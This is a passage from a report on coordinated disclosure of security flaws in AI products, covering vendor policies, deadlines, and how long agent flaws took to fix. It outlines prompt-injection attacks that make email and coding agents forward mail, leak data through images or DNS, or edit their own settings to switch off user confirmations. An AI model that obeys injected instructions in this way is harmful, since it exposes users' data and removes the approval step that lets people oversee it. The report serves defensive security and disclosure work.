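Anthropic's safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who, in its sole judgement, have made a good-faith effort to follow its rules. Those rules forbid testing other people's accounts, disrupting the service and keeping any data. They do not cover systems that a supplier runs for Anthropic, even at an Anthropic web address, and the promise cannot bind other companies or public prosecutors. OpenAI extends safe harbour to research on the behaviour of its models, although its security bounty does not pay for such findings. This wider protection helps people who study jailbreaks and cannot know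 in advance which kind of fault they will find.

Every vendor in the table asks the finder to wait before publishing, which is hard to reconcile with disclosure deadlines. Both Anthropic and OpenAI deny safe harbour to anyone who uses threats. Announcing a publication date is different from demanding payment not to publish, and Anthropic asks finders to include their publication plans in the report. But it also asks them not to publish until it has given written permission. A finder who publishes on the announced date without that permission has broken a rule on which her legal protection depends.

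Under the terms Microsoft updated on 20 November 2026, a finder who imposes a deadline for the fix at any stage loses her claim to a bounty. She can still report the flaw and follow a deadline, but without payment. This gives Microsoft time to test its repairs, but it also means that the finders most willing to press for a quick fix have the most to lose. A finder should read these terms before she sends the report, since a date in her first message may already forfeit the bounty.

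OpenAI comes closest to setting a deadline, as it aims to authorise publication within 90 days. However, under its policy on CVE identifiers, OpenAI and the finder agree on a date only once a fix or sufficient mitigation is in place. If a fix takes four months, it is unclear whether the finder can rely on the 90-day aim or the CVE policy.

### When one flaw affects many vendors

Some flaws come from a design that many products share, so the finder has to notify dozens of companies. Two research teams have published what happened when they did this.

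Models often ignore ordinary prompt injections, which tell an email assistant to do something unrelated to the user's request. Wu and colleagues wrote an injection that imitates a technical notice, such as a warning that the mailbox is full, and presents forwarding or deleting mail as the fix. It worked in 353 of 480 controlled trials (74%), while standard injections worked 5% to 8% of the time. The team then tried it on 63 real applications, using its own accounts and invented mail, and eventually took control of all of them.

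The team reported the problem to the makers of the 63 applications and of four frameworks, which are toolkits that developers use to build such assistants. Of these 67 vendors, 22 acknowledged the risk, including all four framework makers and 18 application makers. The reports led to 16 CVE identifiers, and the vulnerabilities they cover were still not fixed when the team published.

An acknowledgement, or even a CVE, is therefore poor evidence that a repair is near. The study's account of the disclosure gives no dates, so it can't show whether the vendors were slow. It also doesn't distinguish vendors that refused from vendors that never answered, because Wu and colleagues describe the remaining reports as under review or being repaired.

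The team withheld the vendors' names, the CVE identifiers and the complete attack text. This makes the attack harder to copy, but perhaps not by much. All 63 applications failed, so an attacker can reasonably expect other email assistants to fail too. Withholding the names also keeps customers from finding out that their product was among the 63.

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes a flaw in how chatbots deliver answers. Most send each word or fragment as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text but not the size and timing of the pieces, so someone watching the connection, such as an internet provider, can guess the topic. The researchers, both at Microsoft, collected encrypted traffic from 28 models. They asked each model 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, many times over, and thousands of unrelated questions. They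 then trained software to tell the two groups apart. For 17 of the models, they estimated that an eavesdropper could identify a fifth of the money-laundering conversations with no false alarms, even if only about one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic. They extrapolated this estimate from a much smaller test, and real traffic may be messier.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying vendors in June 2025 and published in November. OpenAI and xAI had fixed the problem by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft, for the models it hosts, by October. Other providers declined for various reasons, and several never replied despite repeated messages. McDonald and Bar Or write that they notified 28 providers, but their results cover 28 models from 11 hosts, so the figure may count models. They don't say how many providers declined or how many never replied, and readers can't tell why a particular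 host is missing from the list of those that made a fix.

In this case, Microsoft's security response centre contacted vendors for the finders, which is unusual, and some vendors still did not answer. A university team or lone researcher reporting the same flaw would probably have received fewer replies.

These cases suggest that it helps to work out who can make the repair before sending a report. The forged mailbox notices worked with all six language models, so a report to the model companies alone would not have protected users. In trials by Wu and colleagues, checking with the mail provider whether the mailbox really was full stopped every attack. Application makers can add such a check, and framework makers could add it for many applications at once. But outsiders often cannot tell which model or framework a product runs on. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either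 pass reports on to the model's maker or disclose whose model they use.

Each vendor needs its own report, with evidence from its own product. Anthropic asks for this and promises never to stop finders from reporting similar flaws to other companies. In *Whisper Leak*, results varied a good deal between hosts, and a vendor that sees only another company's figures can easily assume its own product is safer.

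Timing is harder because the vendors will not finish their fixes at the same time. Waiting for the slowest leaves the other vendors' customers uninformed, while publishing after the first fix exposes the vendors that haven't finished. A fix can also reveal the vulnerability. OpenAI and Microsoft added text of random length to each piece of an answer to disguise its size, and anyone who looked at the raw output could have noticed the new text and wondered what it was for while other providers were still vulnerable.

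### Bringing in a coordinator

A finder can bring in a coordinator at the start, for instance when the vendor has no reporting channel or there are dozens of vendors to notify, or later, if a vendor stops answering. Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lets a finder report directly to the vendor or go through a national response team, another coordinator or a private service that will pass the report on privately.

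Reporting to a coordinator such as CERT/CC takes more work than writing to one vendor. In the comparison by Longpre and colleagues, CERT/CC's form had 13 required fields, while Anthropic's had five and OpenAI's security form had four. A coordinator that does not know the product needs the extra detail to decide whether to take the case. The finder should also name every vendor she believes is affected and state whom she has already contacted, on what dates, and when she intends to publish. CERT/CC also accepts anonymous reports, which matters most when the vendor offers no safe harbour. Of the 12 systems compared, only Anthropic's and the AI Incident Database's did the same.

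Whether a finder contacts the vendor or a coordinator first can matter. Anthropic asks finders not to disclose a flaw "to a third party or to the public" without its written confirmation, and Microsoft requires bounty submissions to stay confidential. Read literally, both rules apply to telling a coordinator. A finder who has already filed a bounty report should therefore ask the vendor for permission to involve one, and keep a copy of the request. If she goes to the coordinator first, she may not need permission, but she may have to give up the bounty.

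OpenAI gives itself more freedom when it finds flaws in other companies' products than it gives people who report flaws to it. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* allows it, in some circumstances, to share information about the flaws it finds with CISA or other response teams without the vendor's consent. People who report flaws through OpenAI's bounty programme must use that programme for all communication about them and keep the details confidential until OpenAI releases them. OpenAI has this freedom because somebody must be able to act when a vendor will not, and that reason applies equally to the people who report to OpenAI.

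## Setting the deadline for publication

Vendors usually ask finders to wait for a fix or written permission before publishing. Organisations that regularly look for flaws in other companies' products set their own deadlines. The best known is Google Project Zero's 90-day deadline, which the researcher in the email assistant example copied. In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic both announced much shorter deadlines, mainly because they think attackers using AI will find the same flaws sooner.

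### The main policies

In 2020 Project Zero published every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had released a fix. In 2021 Willis announced a rule known as 90+30. If a vendor released a fix within 90 days, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users had time to install it. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) ended the extra 30 days on 13 November and restored the flat 90-day deadline. The deadline falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The team staged the reduction after consulting the vendors that receive most of its reports, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*. Those vendors feared that a sudden switch would reveal flaws to attackers before the vendors had fixed them.

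Anthropic uses its Claude models to search for flaws in open-source software and, with permission, in closed products. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a deadline of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with reports sent on 1 January 2027. Until then the deadline is 90 days for all flaws. The new deadlines cover only findings that a person has reviewed. Projects that join *OSS Scanner*, a free Anthropic service, receive the models' findings without that review, and the deadlines do not apply to those findings.

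OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left disclosure timelines "open-ended by default" because the company expected its models to find more complex bugs that would take longer to repair. The company keeps the right to publish, for example when it sees a public interest in doing so.

The Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company TrendAI, buys reports of flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors. Its *Disclosure Policy* gives vendors that reply 120 days to fix a flaw. The period used to be 180 days, and the Zero Day Initiative believes the reduction helped shorten vendors' repair times.

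Among security firms that specialise in AI products, Zenity gives vendors 90 days but reserves the right to publish as soon as a fix comes out. It refuses to use any reporting channel that binds it to confidentiality, which rules out bounty programmes such as OpenAI's. HiddenLayer sets a 60-day deadline in one part of its policy and promises vendors 90 days in another. Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also gives two deadlines, 90 days in the introduction and 30 days after the report in the detailed timeline. A vendor that hears from HiddenLayer or Mindgard should ask for the exact publication date in writing.

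### A flaw fixed on day 47

Suppose a finder reports a high-severity flaw on day 0. The vendor replies promptly, never asks for extra time and releases a fix on day 47. No attacker uses the flaw, and nobody else publishes it. Project Zero used a fix on day 47 to explain its 90+30 rule, and the table applies the other policies to the same case. For HiddenLayer and Mindgard, the table uses the shorter of their two periods.

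| Policy | Details appear | Compared with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 90+30 (2021 to November 2026) | Day 77 | 30 days after |
| Project Zero, flat 90 (current) | Day 90 | 43 days after |
| Project Zero, flat 60 (from 2 February 2027) | Day 60 | 13 days after |
| Project Zero, flat 30 (from 3 January 2028) | Day 30 | 17 days before |
| Anthropic, reports sent before 2027 | Day 47 in outline, day 92 in full | Same day, then 45 days after |
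| Anthropic, reports sent from 1 January 2027 | Day 30, perhaps only in outline | 17 days before |
| Zero Day Initiative | About day 47 | On release |
| Zenity | Day 47 or later | On release or later |
| HiddenLayer | Day 60 | 13 days after |
| Mindgard | Day 30 | 17 days before |
| OpenAI | No set day | Unknown |

The rule that Project Zero adopted in November gives this vendor's customers 13 more days to install the fix before the details are published than the old 90+30 rule did. Under 90+30, the details were published 30 days after the fix, however early it came. Under a flat 90 days, an earlier fix gives customers more time. A fix released before day 60 leaves them more than 30 days to install it, while one released on day 85 leaves them five. From February, when the flat period is 60 days, a vendor will have to release its fix before day 30 to give customers more time than the old rule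 did, and once the period is 30 days, no vendor will be able to.

The value of the saved days is uncertain. Silvanovich argues that attackers with language models can work out a flaw from its fix almost at once, so withholding the details protects users very little. If she is right, a flat deadline gives vendors little reward for finishing early and works mostly through the threat of publication before a fix exists.

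Under a flat 30-day deadline, a vulnerability repaired on day 47 would be published 17 days before the fix. For an email assistant, the published text would be a working attack during that time. The vendor can shorten customers' exposure by turning off automatic forwarding on its servers while it finishes the repair. Project Zero wants vendors to prepare measures of this kind, and some vendors have begun to disable the affected code temporarily.

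Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company aims to share details at the deadline or after a patch, whichever comes first, but generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity criticised the same two clauses in the earlier version, which set a 90-day deadline and a 45-day wait. The clauses are compatible if Anthropic publishes an outline first and the full account later. If a patch came out on day 20, the outline would appear then and the full account on day 50.

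If a fix arrives on day 47, the deadline passes before a patch exists. Anthropic might publish everything on day 30, or an outline on day 30 and the rest on day 77, which is 30 days after the fix. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* suggests full publication on day 30, since the company releases its technical record of a finding, including the steps to reproduce it, once the disclosure window closes.

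Written deadlines also do not guarantee publication. About three weeks after Anthropic launched its public ledger of findings, Garrity counted ten that were still secret after the 90-day limit, with 168 more due to reach it within a month. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some critical and high-severity findings were overdue and gave the maintainers of the affected projects another 30 days.

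### Starting, extending and shortening the period

Nearly all these organisations count from the first report and include weekends and holidays. A flaw that Project Zero reported to Apple on 30 October 2026 had a deadline of 28 January 2027. The vendor's triage uses up part of the period. The nine days it took in the email assistant example are a tenth of a 90-day deadline but almost a third of a 30-day one. HiddenLayer's 60 days can start earlier, on the day its researchers discover the flaw. If they need ten days to write the report, the vendor has only 50 left.

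Vendors can ask some finders for an extension. Anthropic may grant 14 days to a maintainer who is making progress. In the day-47 case, that would move publication to day 44, still three days before the fix. HiddenLayer may add 30 days when a patch is close, and Mindgard grants renewable extensions of up to 30 days. Anthropic also negotiates separate timelines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws in a shared technical standard.

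Project Zero used to allow a 14-day grace period but has now abolished it, which could considerably increase the share of flaws published without a fix. The running totals in Project Zero (2019) cover 1,927 reports made from the start of the grace period in 2015 to July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 of those flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period, and Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a fix. Without the grace period, about 15% would have been published unfixed instead of 3%, although some vendors might have worked faster if they had known they would get no extra days.

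Google granted longer extensions for only ten of 2,103 reports, including the one on Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in computer processors that stayed secret for 216 days. Project Zero may still make exceptions for hardware. It will publish early if the vendor asks, and may do so if someone else has already released the details.

#### Judging whether a flaw is fixed

Under the 90+30 policy, Project Zero had to decide whether a vendor had really fixed a flaw, because the publication date depended on it. The team and the vendor sometimes exchanged several messages before they agreed, especially about code that outsiders could not see. Under the flat rule, Project Zero still records whether a flaw is fixed, but this no longer affects the publication date.

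Deciding whether a flaw has been fixed is harder for AI products. Mindgard accepts that a vendor may repair an AI flaw with filters or new standing instructions, without changing the model, but it may reject a repair that people can get around by rewording the prompt. If the vendor has to retrain the model, Mindgard takes that into account when considering an extension, provided that the vendor protects users in the meantime. These tests are sensible, but the publication date depends on the results, and Mindgard and the vendor can easily disagree about them. Zenity's rule is risky because the firm may publish on the day the vendor releases a filter, even if the filter blocks only the reported prompt and a slightly different one still works.

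The Zero Day Initiative sets shorter deadlines when a vendor's first patch fails. TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022) reported that the programme introduced them after seeing too many ineffective patches. Dustin Childs, who works for the programme, complained that it was buying the same bugs several times. A vendor now has 30 days for a critical flaw that attackers are using or are about to use, 60 days for other critical and high-severity flaws if the first patch gives some protection, and 90 days for the rest. A finder could do the same for prompt injection, giving the vendor a shorter second deadline when its first repair closes one route and leaves another open.

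#### Flaws that attackers already use

Project Zero and Anthropic cut the deadline to seven days when attackers are already using a flaw, and Anthropic may add seven more if the maintainer is working on a fix. Mindgard may publish limited advice for defenders before day 30. HiddenLayer reserves the right to publish sooner in such cases and for flaws it thinks could cause severe harm.

Seven days is very short, and Project Zero has not always held to it. Four of its ten exceptions were for exploited flaws, which it published between 23 and 101 days after the report. When an AI product runs on the vendor's servers, the records that would show someone else using the hidden text are usually there too, so the finder may never learn that the shorter deadline should apply unless the vendor tells her.

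#### Vendors that do not reply

Some finders publish sooner if the vendor does not reply. The Zero Day Initiative writes again after five business days and may try an intermediary after another five. It can publish 15 business days (about three weeks) after the first contact, instead of the 120 days it gives vendors that reply. If a vendor does not acknowledge a report within 15 days, HiddenLayer publishes after 45 days.

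Anthropic keeps the original deadline but aims to bring in a coordinator after 15 days without a reply, down from 30. Zenity also keeps its deadline and writes again after 15 days. Mindgard asks for a reply within seven days, but it may approach a coordinator only after at least three attempts to reach the vendor over 30 days or more. Because Mindgard's disclosure timeline is 30 days, the publication date may have arrived by then, leaving the coordinator no time to help.

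### Whether severity should set the deadline

Infosecurity Magazine noted that Anthropic and Project Zero disagree on whether a flaw's severity should affect the deadline. Anthropic gives vendors 15 fewer days for a serious flaw than for a minor one. Project Zero gives the same period for both because, in its view, severity affects only how much users suffer. The magazine quoted the team as saying that severity "does not affect the likelihood that it will be discovered by attackers".

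Severe and minor flaws may be equally likely to be rediscovered, though attackers probably search hardest for the flaws most useful to them. But the expected harm from waiting is the chance of rediscovery multiplied by the damage. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance of finding each of two flaws within a month, and one would expose 1,000 mailboxes and the other ten. A month's delay would then expose an average of 100 mailboxes through the first flaw and one through the second, so a vendor that can repair only one this month should choose the first.

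This does not yet show that the finder should publish the first flaw sooner, because a more serious flaw does more damage both when it is published before a fix and when it is kept secret. The better argument for Anthropic's approach is that vendors have limited staff. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline, and vendors warned it in 2026 that a harsh deadline could make them neglect more severe flaws. Giving minor flaws a later deadline lets engineers fix the serious ones first.

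The drawback is that someone has to rate each flaw. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating when they disagree, so a maintainer who calls a flaw medium instead of high gains 15 days. Anthropic has some reason to defer, since it acknowledged, as Garrity noted, that Claude had rated flaws as more severe than outside reviewers did. The rule would work less well with a vendor that regards a prompt injection as expected behaviour and might not rate its severity at all.

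The two organisations' policies differ less in practice than they appear to. Project Zero says that it reports only flaws of substantial severity, and from January 2028 both organisations will give vendors 30 days for those. A second deadline for less serious flaws is of little use to a team that reports only serious ones, but it makes much more sense for someone who sends a vendor everything that an automated scan finds.

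### Announcing that a report exists

Within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, Project Zero publicly names the vendor and the product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025) introduced this as a trial to help companies that build on other companies' software. Even after the original vendor has a fix, those companies' customers remain exposed until the companies ship it, a delay he called the upstream patch gap. Makers of email assistants that rely on a shared framework are in the same position, and an early notice could prompt them to ask the framework's developers what fix to expect.

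Project Zero argues that the notice is safe because all complex software has flaws, so an attacker gains little from learning that someone has found one in Android's media server, for example. This argument was more convincing when searching for flaws was slow and expensive. Project Zero's list of 3 November 2026 had 14 entries for flaws in Apple's image-decoding software, all reported on 25 August. Such a list may show attackers which component is worth searching with a language model, although popular targets such as Apple's software would attract them anyway.

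Other finders reveal less. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, the Zero Day Initiative lists the vendor's name and the date of the report. Anthropic first publishes only a date and a hash of its record of the finding. It adds the severity ratings after sending the report, and names the project only when the disclosure window closes. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had that record on the earlier date. In the meantime, users learn nothing that would help them protect themselves.

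### Other companies' products and their own

These deadlines apply to vendors that receive reports from these organisations, and customers cannot infer from them how fast the same companies repair their own products. Anthropic's 30-day period generally does not cover flaws that outsiders find in Claude Code, and publishing those still requires the company's permission. Anthropic also excludes outsiders' reports about widely publicised zero-days (flaws made public or attacked before a fix existed) until a patch has been available for 30 days. HiddenLayer gives other vendors as little as 60 days but asks people who find flaws in its own products to give it at least 90.

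Google comes closest to applying the same rule to itself, because Project Zero also reports flaws in Google's products. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero listed six reports that had passed the 90-day deadline without a fix, five of them about Google's Pixel phones or Android. Two of those five dated from 17 March, 231 days earlier.

Outside researchers who report to Google have no equivalent protection. Under Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company will automatically publish reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix. If Google takes a year to fix a flaw, it won't automatically publish the report until at least 13 months after receiving it. Researchers who want to publish sooner have to set their own date, and Google asks them for reasonable notice.

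## Repairing AI agents and how long it takes

A 30-day deadline is fair only if vendors can usually repair a flaw in about that time. For AI agents, repair time depends heavily on the type of repair. Nobody can yet reliably stop a language model from following injected instructions, so most repairs limit what the model can do after an attacker hijacks it.

### Kinds of repair

#### Closing a leak route

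An attacker who has hijacked an assistant still needs a way to get the data out, and images often provide one. When a chat window shows an image stored on another website, the user's computer requests the image from that site. Injected text can make the model show an image whose web address contains the stolen data, so the data appears in the attacker's server log without the user clicking anything. In Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code*, Rehberger describes leaking data from Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, with a demonstration he had written long before. Willison reported that Noma Security found a leak through images in Salesforce's Agentforce. The attacker hid instructions in a web form for sales enquiries, and the AI followed them when an employee asked about the enquiry.

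Vendors can repair leaks through images by loading images only from trusted sites. GitHub went further and turned off images in Copilot Chat, according to BeyondMachines' *CamoLeak*. Like the repair to Antigravity's search tool, either change works however the attacker words the instructions, but it closes only one leak route. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules* lists three routes in Google's coding agent Jules: images, a tool that opens web pages, and programs that the agent could run with unrestricted internet access. Blocking images would have left the other two open.

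#### Limiting network addresses

A vendor can instead list the addresses that the agent may contact. This closes many routes at once, provided that attackers cannot obtain an address the list allows. OpenAI's coding agent Codex came with a suggested list of sites where developers often download software. Willison explained in *The Summer of Johann* that the list included a cloud domain under which anyone can rent a server.

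The software that enforces the list can also fail. SecurityWeek reported two faults in Claude Code's network filter. In the first, a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic allowed all of it, and Anthropic fixed this on 26 November 2025. The researcher Aonan Guan found the second, which let a malformed host name past the filter.

Data can leak even if a computer never connects to a website. Before connecting, the computer asks the domain name system (DNS) for the site's numerical address, and that query reaches a server that the site's owner can control. If the name in the query contains stolen data, the owner receives it. Rehberger found that two coding agents would, without asking the developer, run commands that make such queries. He describes the flaws in Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* and *Amazon Q Developer*, the second of which covers an assistant from Amazon's cloud company,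 AWS.

#### Asking the user first

AWS fixed the Amazon Q leak by requiring the developer's approval for those commands, according to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025). Google made a similar change to Gemini CLI, its command-line agent for developers. The agent now shows the commands it is trying to run and asks for approval of anything suspicious, according to ITPro's *A flaw in Google’s new Gemini CLI tool*.

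Vendors let agents run commands they consider harmless without asking for approval, to spare developers constant requests. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes how the security firm ran its own code on three popular agents by adding unexpected options to such commands. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* describes a flaw of this type, in which AWS had exempted a file-search command as read-only although some of its options start other programs.

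An agent may also be able to change which actions need approval. Rehberger's post on GitHub Copilot describes how injected text could make the agent edit a settings file and turn off all confirmations. He found similar weaknesses in Amp (Embrace The Red, *Amp Code*) and in AWS's coding editor Kiro (Embrace The Red, *AWS Kiro*). AWS now makes Kiro ask for approval before such edits in Supervised mode, but not in Autopilot mode.

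An approval prompt can mislead the user or come too late. The security firm Wiz found that Claude Code's reasoning had identified a file as a link to Claude's own settings, but the tool then asked the developer to approve an edit to what looked like a project file. Anthropic rejected the finding, according to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*. Jules normally proposes a plan for the user to approve, but Rehberger's attack finished before the plan appeared.

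#### Isolating the agent

A sandbox is a closed-off environment that keeps a hijacked agent away from the rest of the computer, but it does not protect anything the developer puts inside, such as source code or passwords for other services. Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* reports that a sandbox also does not stop OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, from leaking data through an image, because the user's own computer requests the image from outside the sandbox.

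Users also have to turn the sandbox on. Tracebit, the security firm that reported the Gemini CLI flaw, noted that Google's agent ran without one by default. Google replied that it shows a permanent red warning to users who run the agent without a sandbox, SC Media reported.

#### Filtering the input or changing the model

A vendor can filter text before the model reads it, which works well against instructions written in invisible characters because ordinary text rarely needs those characters. Sourcegraph seems to have repaired Amp this way, according to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*. OpenAI removes the characters before they reach its models, which also protects other companies' products that use those models. As of August 2025, Anthropic and Google did not do this, so each company building on their models had to add its own filter. Visible text is much harder to filter because an injected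 instruction can look like any other sentence.

Even well-trained models still obey some injections. Michael Stepankin, a researcher at GitHub, tested several models in Copilot and found that Claude Sonnet 4 was the most resistant, but he could still reliably trick it. He concluded that user confirmation was still necessary, The Stack reported. Rehberger found some refusals easy to avoid. Claude Code would not send data to websites known for security testing, but it sent data to his own website.

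If a newer model introduces a flaw, the vendor can return to the older one. Google did this with Gemini after the security firm Tenable showed that an attacker could extract a user's name, location and other saved details. Going back is quick, but users lose the newer model's improvements.

#### Changing only the documentation

AWS's Bedrock service includes a supposedly isolated environment where AI agents run code. Researchers at Phantom Labs reported in September 2025 that data could leak from it through DNS. AWS released a fix in November, withdrew it two weeks later because of technical problems, and by late December had decided to warn customers in its manuals instead, according to Hackread's *Researchers Find Data Leak Risk in AWS Bedrock AI Code Interpreter*.

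A warning does not stop an attack, but customers who read it can keep sensitive data out of the agent's environment. Vendors can also use a warning as a reason to do nothing more. Rehberger made Claude download and run malware through its computer-use feature, which lets the model operate a desktop. According to his *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025), Anthropic closed his report because its disclaimer already mentioned the risk.

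### Server fixes and updates

A vendor can change filters, tools or the model on its own servers without waiting for customers to install a patch. In early June 2026, Microsoft repaired SearchLeak, a flaw that exposed emails and files through Microsoft 365 Copilot, on its servers. Customers did not have to do anything, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*.

Such a repair can take only hours. GitHub fixed a critical flaw in its service in under six hours after Wiz reported it, according to AI Directory. That flaw was not in an AI agent, and GitHub's engineers may have seen at once what to change. Releasing a finished fix can take longer, even on a server. Tenable (2025) reported another flaw to Google, which had verified a fix by 2 August but did not put it into use until 11 August.

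Approval prompts and sandboxes in coding agents usually run on the developer's own computer, so fixing them requires updating the software there. Vendors can install updates automatically, as Anthropic does for most Claude Code users. Anthropic also forced people on old versions to update, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025). Amazon Q users had to restart or upgrade the plugin. Some companies block automatic updates, which lengthens the patch gap.

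Waiting for a scheduled release can take up most of the time between a vulnerability report and the fix reaching users. Rehberger reported an image leak in the Cursor editor on 30 June 2025. According to Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE*, Cursor had resolved it by 7 July but held the fix for its next major version, which came out on 29 July, at least 22 days later.

### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025 Rehberger published 29 posts about security flaws in AI agents, mostly coding agents, under the title "The Month of AI Bugs". Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists them all. He wanted to show developers and users how common these flaws were, and he had first reported them privately to the vendors. According to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), some vendors fixed the flaws within days, while others ignored his reports for months. In Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025),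 he asks the industry to triage and fix flaws faster because attackers now have AI too.

At least 11 of the posts describe flaws that the vendor had already fixed, and eight of those have usable dates for both the report and the fix. The three posts about Amp do not, because Rehberger wrote only that Sourcegraph had fixed one flaw within a few days and the others quickly.

One of the eight is an ordinary access-control error in a program from Anthropic that lets an AI model read files. A user who gave it access to one folder also gave it access to any neighbouring folder whose name began with the first folder's name. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* gives the date of the report, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) gives the date of the corrected version.

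Five fixes come from other finders' reports:

- EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant collect private data for the sender, without a click from the user. Adir Gruss, whose company Aim Security found it, gave the dates to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*.
- Reprompt is the one-click leak in Microsoft's consumer Copilot. The finder describes the attack in Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026), and Red Hot Cyber gives the dates.
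- CoSnitch let a web page plant lasting instructions in the consumer Copilot's memory. The dates come from UNU, the United Nations University.
- The Gemini CLI flaw let injected text run commands that did not appear in the agent's output.
- In 2026 Wiz found that opening a stranger's project with Amazon Q active could run the stranger's code, as Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* explains. Hyrax's *CVE-2026-12957* (2026) gives the dates.

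| Product and flaw | Reported | Fix available | Days | Dates from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, leak through DNS | 26 May 2025 | 6 June 2025 | 11 | Embrace The Red |
| Amazon Q, commands through file search | 4 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 13 | Embrace The Red, AWS |
| Kiro, agent edits its own settings | 15 July 2025 | 1 August 2025 | 17 | Embrace The Red, AWS |
| Amazon Q, code runs when a project opens | 20 April 2026 | 12 May 2026 | 22 | Hyrax |
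| Amazon Q, leak through DNS | 5 July 2025 | 29 July 2025 | 24 | Embrace The Red, AWS |
| Gemini CLI, concealed commands | 27 June 2025 | 25 July 2025 | 28 | SC Media |
| Cursor, leak through images in diagrams | 30 June 2025 | 29 July 2025 | 29 | Embrace The Red |
| Anthropic's file program, access to other folders | 1 June 2025 | 1 July 2025 | 30 | Embrace The Red, GitLab |
| Amazon Q, invisible instructions | 5 July 2025 | 8 August 2025 | 34 | Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* |
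| GitHub Copilot, agent edits its own settings | 29 June 2025 | 12 August 2025 | 44 | Embrace The Red |
| Microsoft Copilot, Reprompt | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | 135 | Red Hot Cyber |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak | January 2025 | About June 2025 | About 150 | Goldman |
| Microsoft Copilot, CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 230 to 260 | UNU |

The median time to fix is 29 days, and times range from 11 days to more than seven months. Four rows use dates from the press or other third parties (Amazon Q in 2026, Gemini CLI, Reprompt and CoSnitch). The median of the other nine is also 29 days. If all three Amp fixes took less than 11 days, adding them to the table would lower the median only to 26 days.

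Eight of the 13 fixes arrived within 30 days, so under a flat 30-day deadline the other five flaws would have become public before they were fixed. Three of the eight took between 28 and 30 days and would have barely met that deadline. Under a 90-day deadline, only the three flaws in Microsoft's assistants would have become public before they were fixed.

The table has no column for vendor acknowledgement because the finders rarely recorded when it happened. The available dates suggest that a quick acknowledgement is a poor predictor of when the fix will come. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* shows that Google confirmed a report one day after receiving it, on 17 April 2025. Two months later, Google's product team was still working on the fix. For the Copilot flaw, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) shows that Microsoft reserved a CVE ten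 days after Rehberger's report and released the fix 34 days after that.

### Why some fixes took months

Every fix in the table that took 44 days or less was for a coding agent or a developer's tool. The other three, all for Microsoft's general assistants, took 135 days or more. Microsoft runs those assistants largely on its own servers and could have released a finished repair quickly, so the delay must have come earlier, while engineers were working out what to change.

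Gruss told Goldman that EchoLeak was so new that it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the flaw to them. Microsoft tried a fix in April 2025 and found further problems in May. Gruss considered five months very long to fix a flaw of this kind, but Aim Security waited for the complete fix before publishing.

Many of the coding agents' flaws were simpler to fix. As far as Rehberger could tell from the code, AWS fixed the file-search flaw by requiring approval for one command. An office assistant cannot reasonably ask its user to approve every email it reads, so its vendor has to find the ways data could leak. All three slow cases involve Microsoft, though, so the delay could also reflect how that company organises repairs.

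### What the figures leave out

The table includes only flaws that the vendor fixed and for which someone published the dates, so it omits any that the finder and vendor kept quiet. It also omits the three Amp cases, probably because they went so smoothly that Rehberger saw no need for a detailed timeline. The omission of unfixed flaws probably matters more. OpenHands, for example, had no fix almost five months after his report.

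Including unfixed flaws would raise the median. Adding five flaws that vendors had left open for more than 44 days to the table would raise it from 29 days to 39. With 13 unfixed flaws, each open for longer than CoSnitch was, half of all the flaws would either have taken more than seven months to fix or still be open. Nobody knows how many flaws remain unfixed, so 29 days is best understood as the time a vendor needs once it has decided to act.

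The sample is also narrow. Rehberger supplied eight of the 13 cases and reported all eight between late May and mid-July 2025, shortly before his August series. Vendors that knew about the series may have worked faster than usual. AWS accounts for five cases and Microsoft for four, while OpenAI and Salesforce have none.

Some vendors knew about a flaw before the date in the table. Anthropic was already tracking the file program's flaw when Rehberger reported it, because Elad Beber had found it first. Microsoft was also already tracking the Copilot flaw, which two other people had found independently. After Anthropic and Microsoft learned of these flaws, customers remained exposed for longer than 30 and 44 days, respectively.

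### Why the speed of a fix matters for AI agents

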